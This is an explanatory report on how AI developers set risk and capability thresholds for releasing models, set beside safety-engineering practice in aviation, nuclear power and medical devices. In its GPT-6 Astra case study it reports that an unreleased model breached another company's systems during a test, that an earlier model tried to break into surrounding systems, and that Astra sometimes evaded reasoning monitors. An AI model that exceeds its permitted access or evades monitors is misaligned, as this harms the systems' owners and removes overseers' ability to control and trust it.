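# How AI developers decide how much risk is acceptable when they release a model

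## What a developer decides when it releases a model

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. When one of these companies finishes a new model, it must decide whether and how to release it. It can open the model to everyone through an app, offer it only to customers it has vetted, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that anyone can run a copy. A model that helps a biologist plan an experiment may also help someone grow a dangerous virus, and a model that finds security flaws for the people who repair them can also find those flaws for thieves. Safeguards reduce these dangers but don't remove them, so a company that releases such a model accepts some risk. Most of the people who would bear that risk have no say in the decision.

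Since September 2023 developers have published policies for making this choice, known as safety frameworks, which deal only with severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that every member's framework covers at least two of three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. Developers share no exact definition of "severe", though the Forum refers to serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026) leaves lesser harms to the company's usage policy and other work.

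### Risk before and after safeguards

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Multiplying the two treats a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths as equal, because both come to one expected death. A regulator who worries more about disasters than about accidents will want to treat them differently. A limit on risk can do that by pairing each level of severity with a maximum likelihood, and Koessler and colleagues think limits with several such pairs are much more common than limits with one. A limit can also use an event that could lead to harm in place of a level of severity. In their example, a company might accept a release that raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

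Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model: training it to refuse harmful requests, catching misuse with filters, limiting who gets access, monitoring, and protecting the weights against theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model released without safeguards would have a 4 in 10,000 chance each year of helping bring about an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that safeguards would prevent three quarters of those attacks. The remaining chance, 1 in 10,000 a year, is the *residual risk*, which the developer accepts by releasing the model.

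Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a real model with much confidence. AI developers have nothing comparable to nuclear engineers' long records of how often components fail. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' estimates are mostly qualitative, and that many of the numbers that do exist come from consulting experts.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do, for instance "the model can help a novice make a known pathogen". A *risk threshold* limits the harm itself, for instance "the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people may not rise by more than X". If p₀ is that chance without the model, and p₁ the chance once the developer has released the model behind its safeguards, the rule permits release only when

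p₁ − p₀ ≤ X.

Assuming that none of the attacks would have happened without the invented model, the developer may release it if X is 1 in 1,000 but not if X is 1 in 100,000.

A developer can test for a capability fairly directly, by setting the model tasks or by giving novices access to it and watching how far they get. To turn the result into a risk, the developer would also need to know how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many of them could get past the filters, and how often the laboratory work would fail anyway. Those facts can change while the model stays the same. They also depend on the form of release, since a user who holds the weights can strip out protections that a user of an app cannot touch. For these reasons Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds the more principled tool and capability thresholds the more usable one. They advise companies to set risk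 thresholds first, use them to help choose the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the latter. (Lawmakers sometimes use a cruder measure still, the amount of computation that went into training. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues regard this as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.)

A developer can usually still release a model that crosses a capability threshold, but it must add safeguards and then decide whether they are enough. The Frontier Model Forum calls the test for this decision an acceptable deployment threshold, or residual risk threshold. The company settles how much risk it will accept when it applies this test. The Forum's examples rely heavily on adverbs to set the standard: OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential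 harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" the risks.

### One release from start to finish

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It had published its reasoning in instalments over the previous four weeks, so readers can follow the decision step by step.

The work starts with a *threat model*, an account of the paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. Analysts may start with a catastrophe and ask how a model could contribute to it, or start with the model's abilities and ask where they could lead. The Forum recommends doing both. For Astra the danger was cyberattack, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two paths to it. A malicious person could use the model to break into well-protected systems, or the model could break into them without being asked. OpenAI had reason to take the second path seriously because another of its unreleased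 models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test.

The developer next tests what the model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might include material about those flaws, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a test outside the benchmarks, experts had Astra target a hardened browser, and it built an attack that took control of the host computer once the browser opened a single file. OpenAI ran the benchmark tests with the wider access it gives to defenders, not in the configuration ordinary users get. That is the right choice for this step,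 because the aim is to learn what the model can do before restrictions limit it.

The developer then compares the results with its thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. No benchmark score directly shows whether a model meets that description. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said only that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met it, the first of its models to do so.

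OpenAI had begun adding safeguards before it reached that conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also extended automated monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with decoy targets, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when the production safeguards were off, while Astra never tried to. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group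 of testers at first, and planned to give more defenders access later.

OpenAI judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The evidence for this judgement is substantial, but it covers only parts of the system. The model refused 91.5% of jailbreaks, so roughly one in twelve got past its own training, though filters and account monitoring could still stop them. Neither that figure nor the decoy result is an estimate of how likely a severe cyberattack has become, and *Path to Astra* gives no such estimate. Some of the evidence also counted against this judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed that against its finding that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol, and released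 the model.

At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, but *Path to Astra* gives the verdict as what "we believe" and does not say who approved it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on the company's own risk assessments.

OpenAI published the system card on the day of release, so most outsiders could examine the detailed evidence only after the decision had taken effect. It has revised the card several times since. On 9 September it added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, which applies directly to the decoy result.

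### Where each step is on record

A reader needs more than one document to reconstruct a release decision. The safety framework contains the rules. A *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model, describes that model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, which covers all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

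Anthropic's Risk Report comes closest to a full account of residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. Anthropic requires the report to describe this risk for each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In the August 2026 *Risk Report*, the chapter on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) presents a threat model, eight claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and an overall assessment.

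| Step | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Safety framework for the kinds of harm; Risk Report for the detailed paths |
| Capability tests | System card; Risk Report |
| Comparison with the threshold | Safety framework for the wording; system card or Risk Report for the finding |
| Safeguards | Safety framework for the standard; system card or Risk Report for the measures |
| Residual risk | Risk Report at Anthropic; system card and launch announcements at OpenAI |
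| Sign-off | Safety framework, for who holds the authority |
| Publication | Safety framework for the duty to publish; change logs for later corrections |

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Version 2, the current version of that framework, dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

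### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI followed with a test version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

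At the AI Seoul Summit the same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The companies promised to set out the thresholds at which they would consider severe risks "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The UK government quoted them as committing to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold. Separately, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds.

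Koessler and colleagues point out that the companies' promise allowed signatories to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting of use. A company could keep the promise by listing dangerous capabilities without ever naming a level of risk. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 has made part of this voluntary practice law by requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk.

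The word "intolerable" implies a limit, and an outsider can ask three questions about it. Has the developer put the limit in numbers, so that somebody else could tell when a model exceeds it? Who set it? In Astra's case, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. And how does the practice compare with engineering in fields such as aviation, where American guidance caps the probability of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour?

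## How safety engineering decides what risk is acceptable

After decades of work, regulators of dangerous industries still use several kinds of criteria to decide what risk is acceptable. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a 2001 report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), groups these criteria by the principle behind them. Some are based on equity: everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so the regulator limits the risk anyone may bear, whatever the benefits. Others are based on utility and compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. A third group requires only that the operator use state-of-the-art controls.

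Each idea has problems when used alone. Fixed limits often force decisions about unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A rule based only on technology would, in HSE's example, require furniture makers to use the equipment that keeps a medicines factory clinically clean. Most criteria in use therefore combine these ideas.

### Limits on the risk to one person

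The UK's Health and Safety Executive uses a framework called the tolerability of risk, which has three bands. If a risk is *unacceptable*, the regulator rules out the activity, however useful, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. If a risk is *broadly acceptable*, people treat it as trivial in daily life, and the regulator will not usually press for further measures to reduce it. *Tolerable* risks fall between the two. People put up with them for benefits such as jobs or electricity, on the understanding that somebody has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable, and reviews them periodically.

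HSE put figures on the boundaries for risk of death. A risk becomes unacceptable above a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears it for society's benefit. It becomes broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 for either. HSE chose the lowest figure because it adds almost nothing to a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime, and because it is roughly the risk people already run from electricity.

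HSE derived the upper limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and it concedes that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 workers in British construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying were killed at work, both far below the limit for workers. HSE is much stricter when avoiding a risk costs less. For example, it advises planning authorities against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a yearly risk above 10 in a million, a tenth of the public limit, because refusing permission costs little compared with rebuilding a plant that already stands beside houses.

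The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, uses the same figures for risk to the public. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), revised in January 2020, sets two levels for each target. Risk is unacceptable above the Basic Safety Level and broadly acceptable below the Basic Safety Objective. For the risk that an accident kills a person living off the site, these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per person per year, added up over every facility on the site. Koessler and colleagues give the figures "per plant-year", which would allow more risk to people who live beside a site with several reactors. ONR has a separate target for single facilities, which allows larger radiation doses only at lower frequencies. A facility that just met the limit at every dose level would expose its most exposed neighbour to a risk of about 1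 in 100,000 a year, leaving room for other facilities on the site.

Most of these targets are guidance for inspectors, and only the two that cap radiation doses in normal operation are legally binding. ONR expects a new plant to meet every Basic Safety Level, but an old plant that misses one can keep running if its operator shows that no improvement is practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk later. HSE never intended the nuclear limits to apply unchanged in every industry. It explained in its 1992 paper on nuclear risk that hazards differ between industries and that people accept some more readily than others.

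The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its limits in proportion to the risks people already face. Under its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills someone living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of the risk Americans generally face from all other accidents, and the risk that it gives them a fatal cancer should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These limits are roughly 1 in 2,000,000 and 1 in 500,000 a year. Engineers find it hard to work with such small risks, so the Commission's staff use substitute measures, chiefly that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Koessler and colleagues single out the American nuclear regulator because it uses risk limits to determine what safety measures are adequate, whereas most industries compare each risk estimate directly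 with the limit. Because the goals are relative, reactors would have to become safer if American roads became much safer.

### One in a billion flight-hours

The limit in aviation applies to one failure condition at a time, for instance the loss of all control over an aircraft's elevators. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on system design, and its European counterpart, derive the number in three steps. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe causes. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failure conditions that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

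10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

A fleet that flies ten million hours a year would expect each of these failures about once a century. The accident rate in this calculation was observed and the one-tenth share is approximate, but the figure of 100 failure conditions is a convention that the guidance calls arbitrary. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have ten times the intended risk. Regulators started from the accident rate of aircraft already in service and required the systems of new designs to do no worse, without asking how many crashes the public ought to accept.

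In addition to limiting how often catastrophic failures may occur, the FAA's rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable engineers calculate that failure to be. The rule accepts higher frequencies for less severe failures, up to 1 in 10 million flight-hours for hazardous failures and 1 in 100,000 for major ones.

### Limits on many deaths at once

A limit on the risk to one person does not distinguish frequent small accidents from rare disasters. If each of 100,000 people living around a plant has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by it in a given year, the plant might kill one person every ten years on average, or all 100,000 in a single accident that happens once in a million years.

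Engineers show the difference on an *FN-curve*, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people, plotted against N. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the plant's curve to stay below it. HSE sets one point on such a line by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of one is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure goes back to Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived among major industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The figure is therefore based on a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

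The nuclear limit has a similar origin. ONR sets its Basic Safety Level for accidents that kill 100 or more people at 1 in 100,000 per year, and its objective at 1 in 10 million. It traces the approach to the 1990 Barnes report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station. ONR's limit is ten times stricter than HSE's, if we assume, as is common, that an accident with twice the deaths may happen half as often. On that assumption, HSE's Canvey Island point allows an accident with 100 deaths once in 10,000 years. ONR also counts more deaths, because it includes cancers over the following century, though only within the UK. Most of these cancers come from very low doses spread over a very large population. The arithmetic doesn't explain why ONR's limit is stricter. The most likely reason is that people fear a nuclear accident more than a chemical one.

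Public concern can override a risk calculation. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though the historic risk of death was low and the government normally reserves licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE presents this as a case where public concern rightly outweighed the calculated risk. A sceptic could equally conclude that regulators follow such calculations only when the public is not upset.

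### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a British operator meets every limit, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 still requires it, like other employers, to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, in its October 2025 edition, summarises the duty as two questions for the operator: what more could you do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't you do it? The operator may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice in money, time or trouble would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk, a test that comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. Profit lost during a shutdown counts as part of the sacrifice, but the company's ability to afford the measure is irrelevant.

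A hypothetical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10 people, and it will run for another 20 years. A new safety system would halve the chance of the accident.

- Expected deaths without the system: 1/1,000 × 10 × 20 = 0.2
- Expected deaths with it: 0.1
- Expected lives saved: 0.1

If the analyst values preventing one death at £2 million, the system is worth £200,000. (The £2 million is only for illustration. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, a figure borrowed from the appraisal of road schemes.) Under a plain comparison of cost and benefit, the company should buy the system at any price below £200,000. Under ALARP, it must buy the system even if the price exceeds the benefit, up to £600,000 with a disproportion factor of 3. These figures leave out injuries, damage to property and any discounting of later years.

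The law sets no definitive figure for the factor, so choosing one is a matter of judgement. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. He suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for higher risks to the public. At 10, the company in the example would have to spend up to £2 million, so the choice of factor can affect the outcome more than any of the engineering data.

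The example also shows why a regulator would look at more than cost. If the same ten people are always in the danger area, each faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death every year. That is the most that is tolerable for workers and ten times the limit for members of the public. Even with the new system, members of the public would face five times their limit. ONR does not let a cost-benefit analysis justify an intolerable risk, and it does not accept one as the whole argument for a tolerable risk. A risk can be as low as practicable and still be unacceptable. An operator can also be in breach for skipping a cheap improvement, even if the risk is so small that inspectors leave it alone.

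Operators make most ALARP decisions by adopting what the regulator calls *relevant good practice*, the controls that have reduced the risk far enough in similar circumstances, rather than by doing arithmetic. ONR regards good practice as only a starting point for new or unusual hazards and expects a more detailed argument. HSE likewise wants stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible.

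### Comparison with an older system, or with the benefits

French railway engineers require a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, so they don't have to name an acceptable level of risk. This rule is called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), and the European railway standard EN 50126 describes it alongside ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Because the rule compares overall safety, a driverless metro may introduce a hazard that the old line never had, provided that it removes at least as much risk elsewhere.

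Engineers can apply the rule without putting a price on a life or debating how many deaths are too many, and it keeps safety from slipping as technology changes. But the old system's level of risk becomes the standard for the new one, whether or not that level was good. The rule also requires an equivalent system with a record long enough to compare, and the first machine of its kind has no such predecessor.

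Makers of medical devices weigh risk against benefit, but only late in the process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes general management standards, in which "risk" can include welcome effects, from safety standards, in which it means only harm. The medical device standard, ISO 14971, is a safety standard. The manufacturer first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates each risk and reduces it, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort by printing a warning. If a risk still exceeds the criteria and reducing it further is not practicable, the manufacturer may consider whether the medical benefits outweigh it. If they do not, the manufacturer must change the device or restrict its use. Finally, it judges all the remaining risks together.

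ISO 14971 sets no numerical limit on risk, and it would be hard to find one that suited both a thermometer and an implanted defibrillator. A defibrillator that sometimes gives a painful, needless shock can be well worth having for a patient whose heart might otherwise stop. The risk is also easier to justify because the patient who bears it gets the benefit and can usually refuse the device, whereas most families living next to a chemical plant have not been asked whether they accept its risks.

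### Who sets the numbers

In Britain, several institutions help decide how much risk is acceptable. Parliament created the duty to reduce risk, judges supplied the test of gross disproportion, and regulators set the figures, sometimes after a public inquiry or a decision by ministers. American nuclear regulators consulted the public on their safety goals. In aviation, the binding rule requires only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", which the regulator defines in guidance as one in a billion. France's transport decrees require a comparison with existing systems. Medical devices are the main exception, because manufacturers set their own criteria, although an outside body or a government agency reviews the file for riskier devices before they go on sale.

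Britain is now revising its nuclear rules. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that the nuclear industry has come to interpret the tolerability framework too cautiously. Its main example is ONR's objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose that a member of the public receives from a site. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government promised to have a panel of experts define the framework's terms for nuclear power, and to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which it hoped to finalise by the end of 2026. It also plans to let ONR take economic growth, climate and national security into account. Under ONR's guidance from October 2025, considerations such as "keeping the lights on" are outside its authority.

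According to the law firm Burges Salmon, one judgment in a 2011 case before the UK's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. A taskforce that reported to the government in November 2025 wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a simpler test of proportionality. If ministers lowered the factor from 3 to 1, the company in the example above could stop spending at £200,000, and the accepted risk would rise without any change to the limits.

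ONR (2026) opened a consultation on new principles in July and planned to publish them by the end of the year. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the limits on individual deaths and on accidents that kill 100 or more. It renames the lower boundary a "regulatory focus level" to make clear that it marks where inspectors stop looking and is not a target for operators. The boundary for public dose rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. When the consultation opened, ONR was still waiting for the expert panel's findings, which the government had wanted by June. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors, though it said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

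### How an operator shows that it meets a limit

Operators and regulators can measure the risk of a common harm by counting how often it happens. HSE used five years of records to estimate that domestic and other gas use killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain. Nobody can do the same for an accident expected once in 100,000 years, so engineers break it down into smaller failures that they have seen often enough to measure.

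One common tool is the *fault tree*. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works downwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose that a reactor loses its cooling only if two pumps both fail, and that each pump fails on 1 in 100 occasions when operators need it. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. But if a flood, or the same mistake by a maintenance crew, would disable both pumps on 1 in 1,000 occasions, the chance of losing cooling is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times as high. The main difficulty with a fault tree is knowing whether the analyst has included all the important causes of failure, such as the flood.

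For a whole nuclear plant, engineers combine many such trees in a *probabilistic safety analysis*, which estimates how often accidents of each size should happen. ONR expects operators to test the analysis's models against experiments or real experience where they can, justify any extrapolation beyond the available data, and keep collecting failure rates throughout the plant's life. Operators may not hide a month of high risk by averaging it over the year. ONR also tells its inspectors that changing a number slightly "does not make an unsafe situation safe", so they should stay out of arguments about small refinements that would bring an estimate under a target.

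The results go into a *safety case*, which ONR defines as "a structured argument, supported by evidence". It sets out claims about safety, with the arguments and evidence for each. In its chapter on ALARP, EDF Energy's *PCSR*, the pre-construction safety report for the UK version of the EPR reactor, compares the plant's estimated risks with the regulator's numerical targets. The operator owns the safety case and an inspector assesses it, though sheer length can make a bad one look good. The UK government complains that nuclear safety cases have become excessively detailed and now serve mainly to satisfy regulators. ONR cautions that a safety case does not make a plant safe unless the operator does what it requires.

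### Estimates that failed and claims that nobody can test

The space shuttle is a classic example of a risk estimate with too little evidence to support it. After *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission on the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

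The record available at the time should have ruled out the managers' figure. A range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Even with generous allowances for experience and special care, Feynman thought a failure rate much below 1 in 100 was unachievable. He also found that managers had treated earlier successes as proof of safety, although hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on several of those flights and the design did not allow for such erosion. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 shuttle missions and lost two vehicles with their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68. That was slightly worse than the engineers had estimated and more than a thousand times worse than the managers had.

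NASA's managers had evidence that they failed to use. For software the evidence may be impossible to get, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, a tester needs

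T ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

without a single failure, which is about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 34 years, provided that the test conditions matched real use closely and nobody changed the program along the way. If engineers find a fault and repair it, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the clock starts again.

Butler and Finelli considered the likely ways around this problem. Engineers could plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults and project the curve forward, but they would have to project it to rates several powers of ten below any they had observed. Alternatively, several teams could write the same program separately, so that the majority output overrides an error in one version. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together extremely rarely if their failures were independent. John Knight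 and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of a program, written separately by students at two universities. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, apparently because different programmers make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Such parts have a shared effect like that of the flood on the two pumps, but nobody knows how to estimate the chance that they will make several versions fail together.

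Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 and offered a rule of thumb. If all you know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, you can give it roughly even odds of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours of testing without a failure is therefore very weak evidence about the next billion hours. These limits of testing also apply to AI models, because they are software.

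Aviation regulators have adapted by not requiring a failure rate for software. Under DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, the severity of a possible failure determines how rigorously developers must specify, review and test a program, but meeting even the strictest level does not justify assigning the program a failure rate. The one-in-a-billion calculation covers hardware whose parts engineers can test until they fail, and passengers rely on developers and reviewers to have written and checked the software carefully.

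## Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

AI developers cannot measure how often a model will help cause a catastrophe, so they set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. This compromise is much like aviation's treatment of software. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have such a threshold for biological weapons, and all except Anthropic have one for cyberattacks.

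### Who gets help, and to do what

Most thresholds combine a kind of person, a harmful task and a word for how much the model must help. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. This report takes the wording for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon from METR's December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

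**Biological weapons**

| Developer and level | Who gets help | To do what | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and use a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | "functionally substitute" |
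| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create known threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or let the model run the whole process itself | "enable" |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks in set reference scenarios | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
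| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill; well-resourced experts | Spread known weapons; make high-impact or new ones | "uniquely enable" |
| Microsoft, High | People with a scientific education; PhD-level experts | Make known weapons; make new ones | "meaningful uplift" |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled people; PhD-level experts | Make known weapons; make highly dangerous new ones | "significantly lowers the barriers"; "meaningful uplift" |
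| Amazon | Non-experts | Reliably produce and use a weapon | "material uplift" |

The risk depends heavily on who gets the help. Millions of people hold a science degree, while Anthropic puts the number of world-leading specialists it has in mind in the hundreds. A model that lets any science graduate make a known pathogen greatly increases the number of possible attackers. A model that can stand in for a top specialist adds fewer attackers but lets them make worse weapons. The companies are fairly specific about the people and the tasks, but much less specific about how much help counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material".

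**Cyberattacks**

| Developer and level | Who gets help | To do what | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | | |
| OpenAI, High | Any attacker | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | "removes existing bottlenecks" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a goal | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | "without human intervention" |
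| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Any attacker | Carry out high-impact attacks | "sufficient uplift" |
| Meta | Any attacker | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | "automated" |
| Microsoft | Any attacker | Carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | "significant" uplift |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled attackers | Find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | "material uplift" |

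Anthropic's policy covers only the most extreme harms, which it describes as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's policy covers harms starting at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This difference may explain why OpenAI's Astra could cross a cyber threshold that has no counterpart in Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) accepts that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds it odd to leave them out of the core threats.

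### From a threat model to a threshold

OpenAI sets capability thresholds for a danger only if it meets five criteria. The capability must plausibly lead to the harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability with tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

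OpenAI currently has no capability threshold for nuclear weapons. It reasons that building them requires scarce materials and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The company still researches the subject and trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons. If a risk must be measurable to get a threshold, a developer may set none for a grave danger because it cannot test for it.

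Once a danger qualifies for a threshold, analysts look for what limits attackers. OpenAI's biological tests divide making a weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing enough of the agent), formulation and release. Its High threshold addresses more frequent terrorism by groups without state backing, using existing agents. These groups mostly lack skill, so a model meets the threshold if it gives novices that skill. The Critical threshold addresses a new agent that spreads easily and could kill millions. Novices are unlikely to invent one even with help, so OpenAI asks what the model could do for an expert, or do by itself with laboratory equipment.

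Google DeepMind describes the same procedure more formally. It traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. If the analysts overlook a path, a model can be dangerous while staying below every level.

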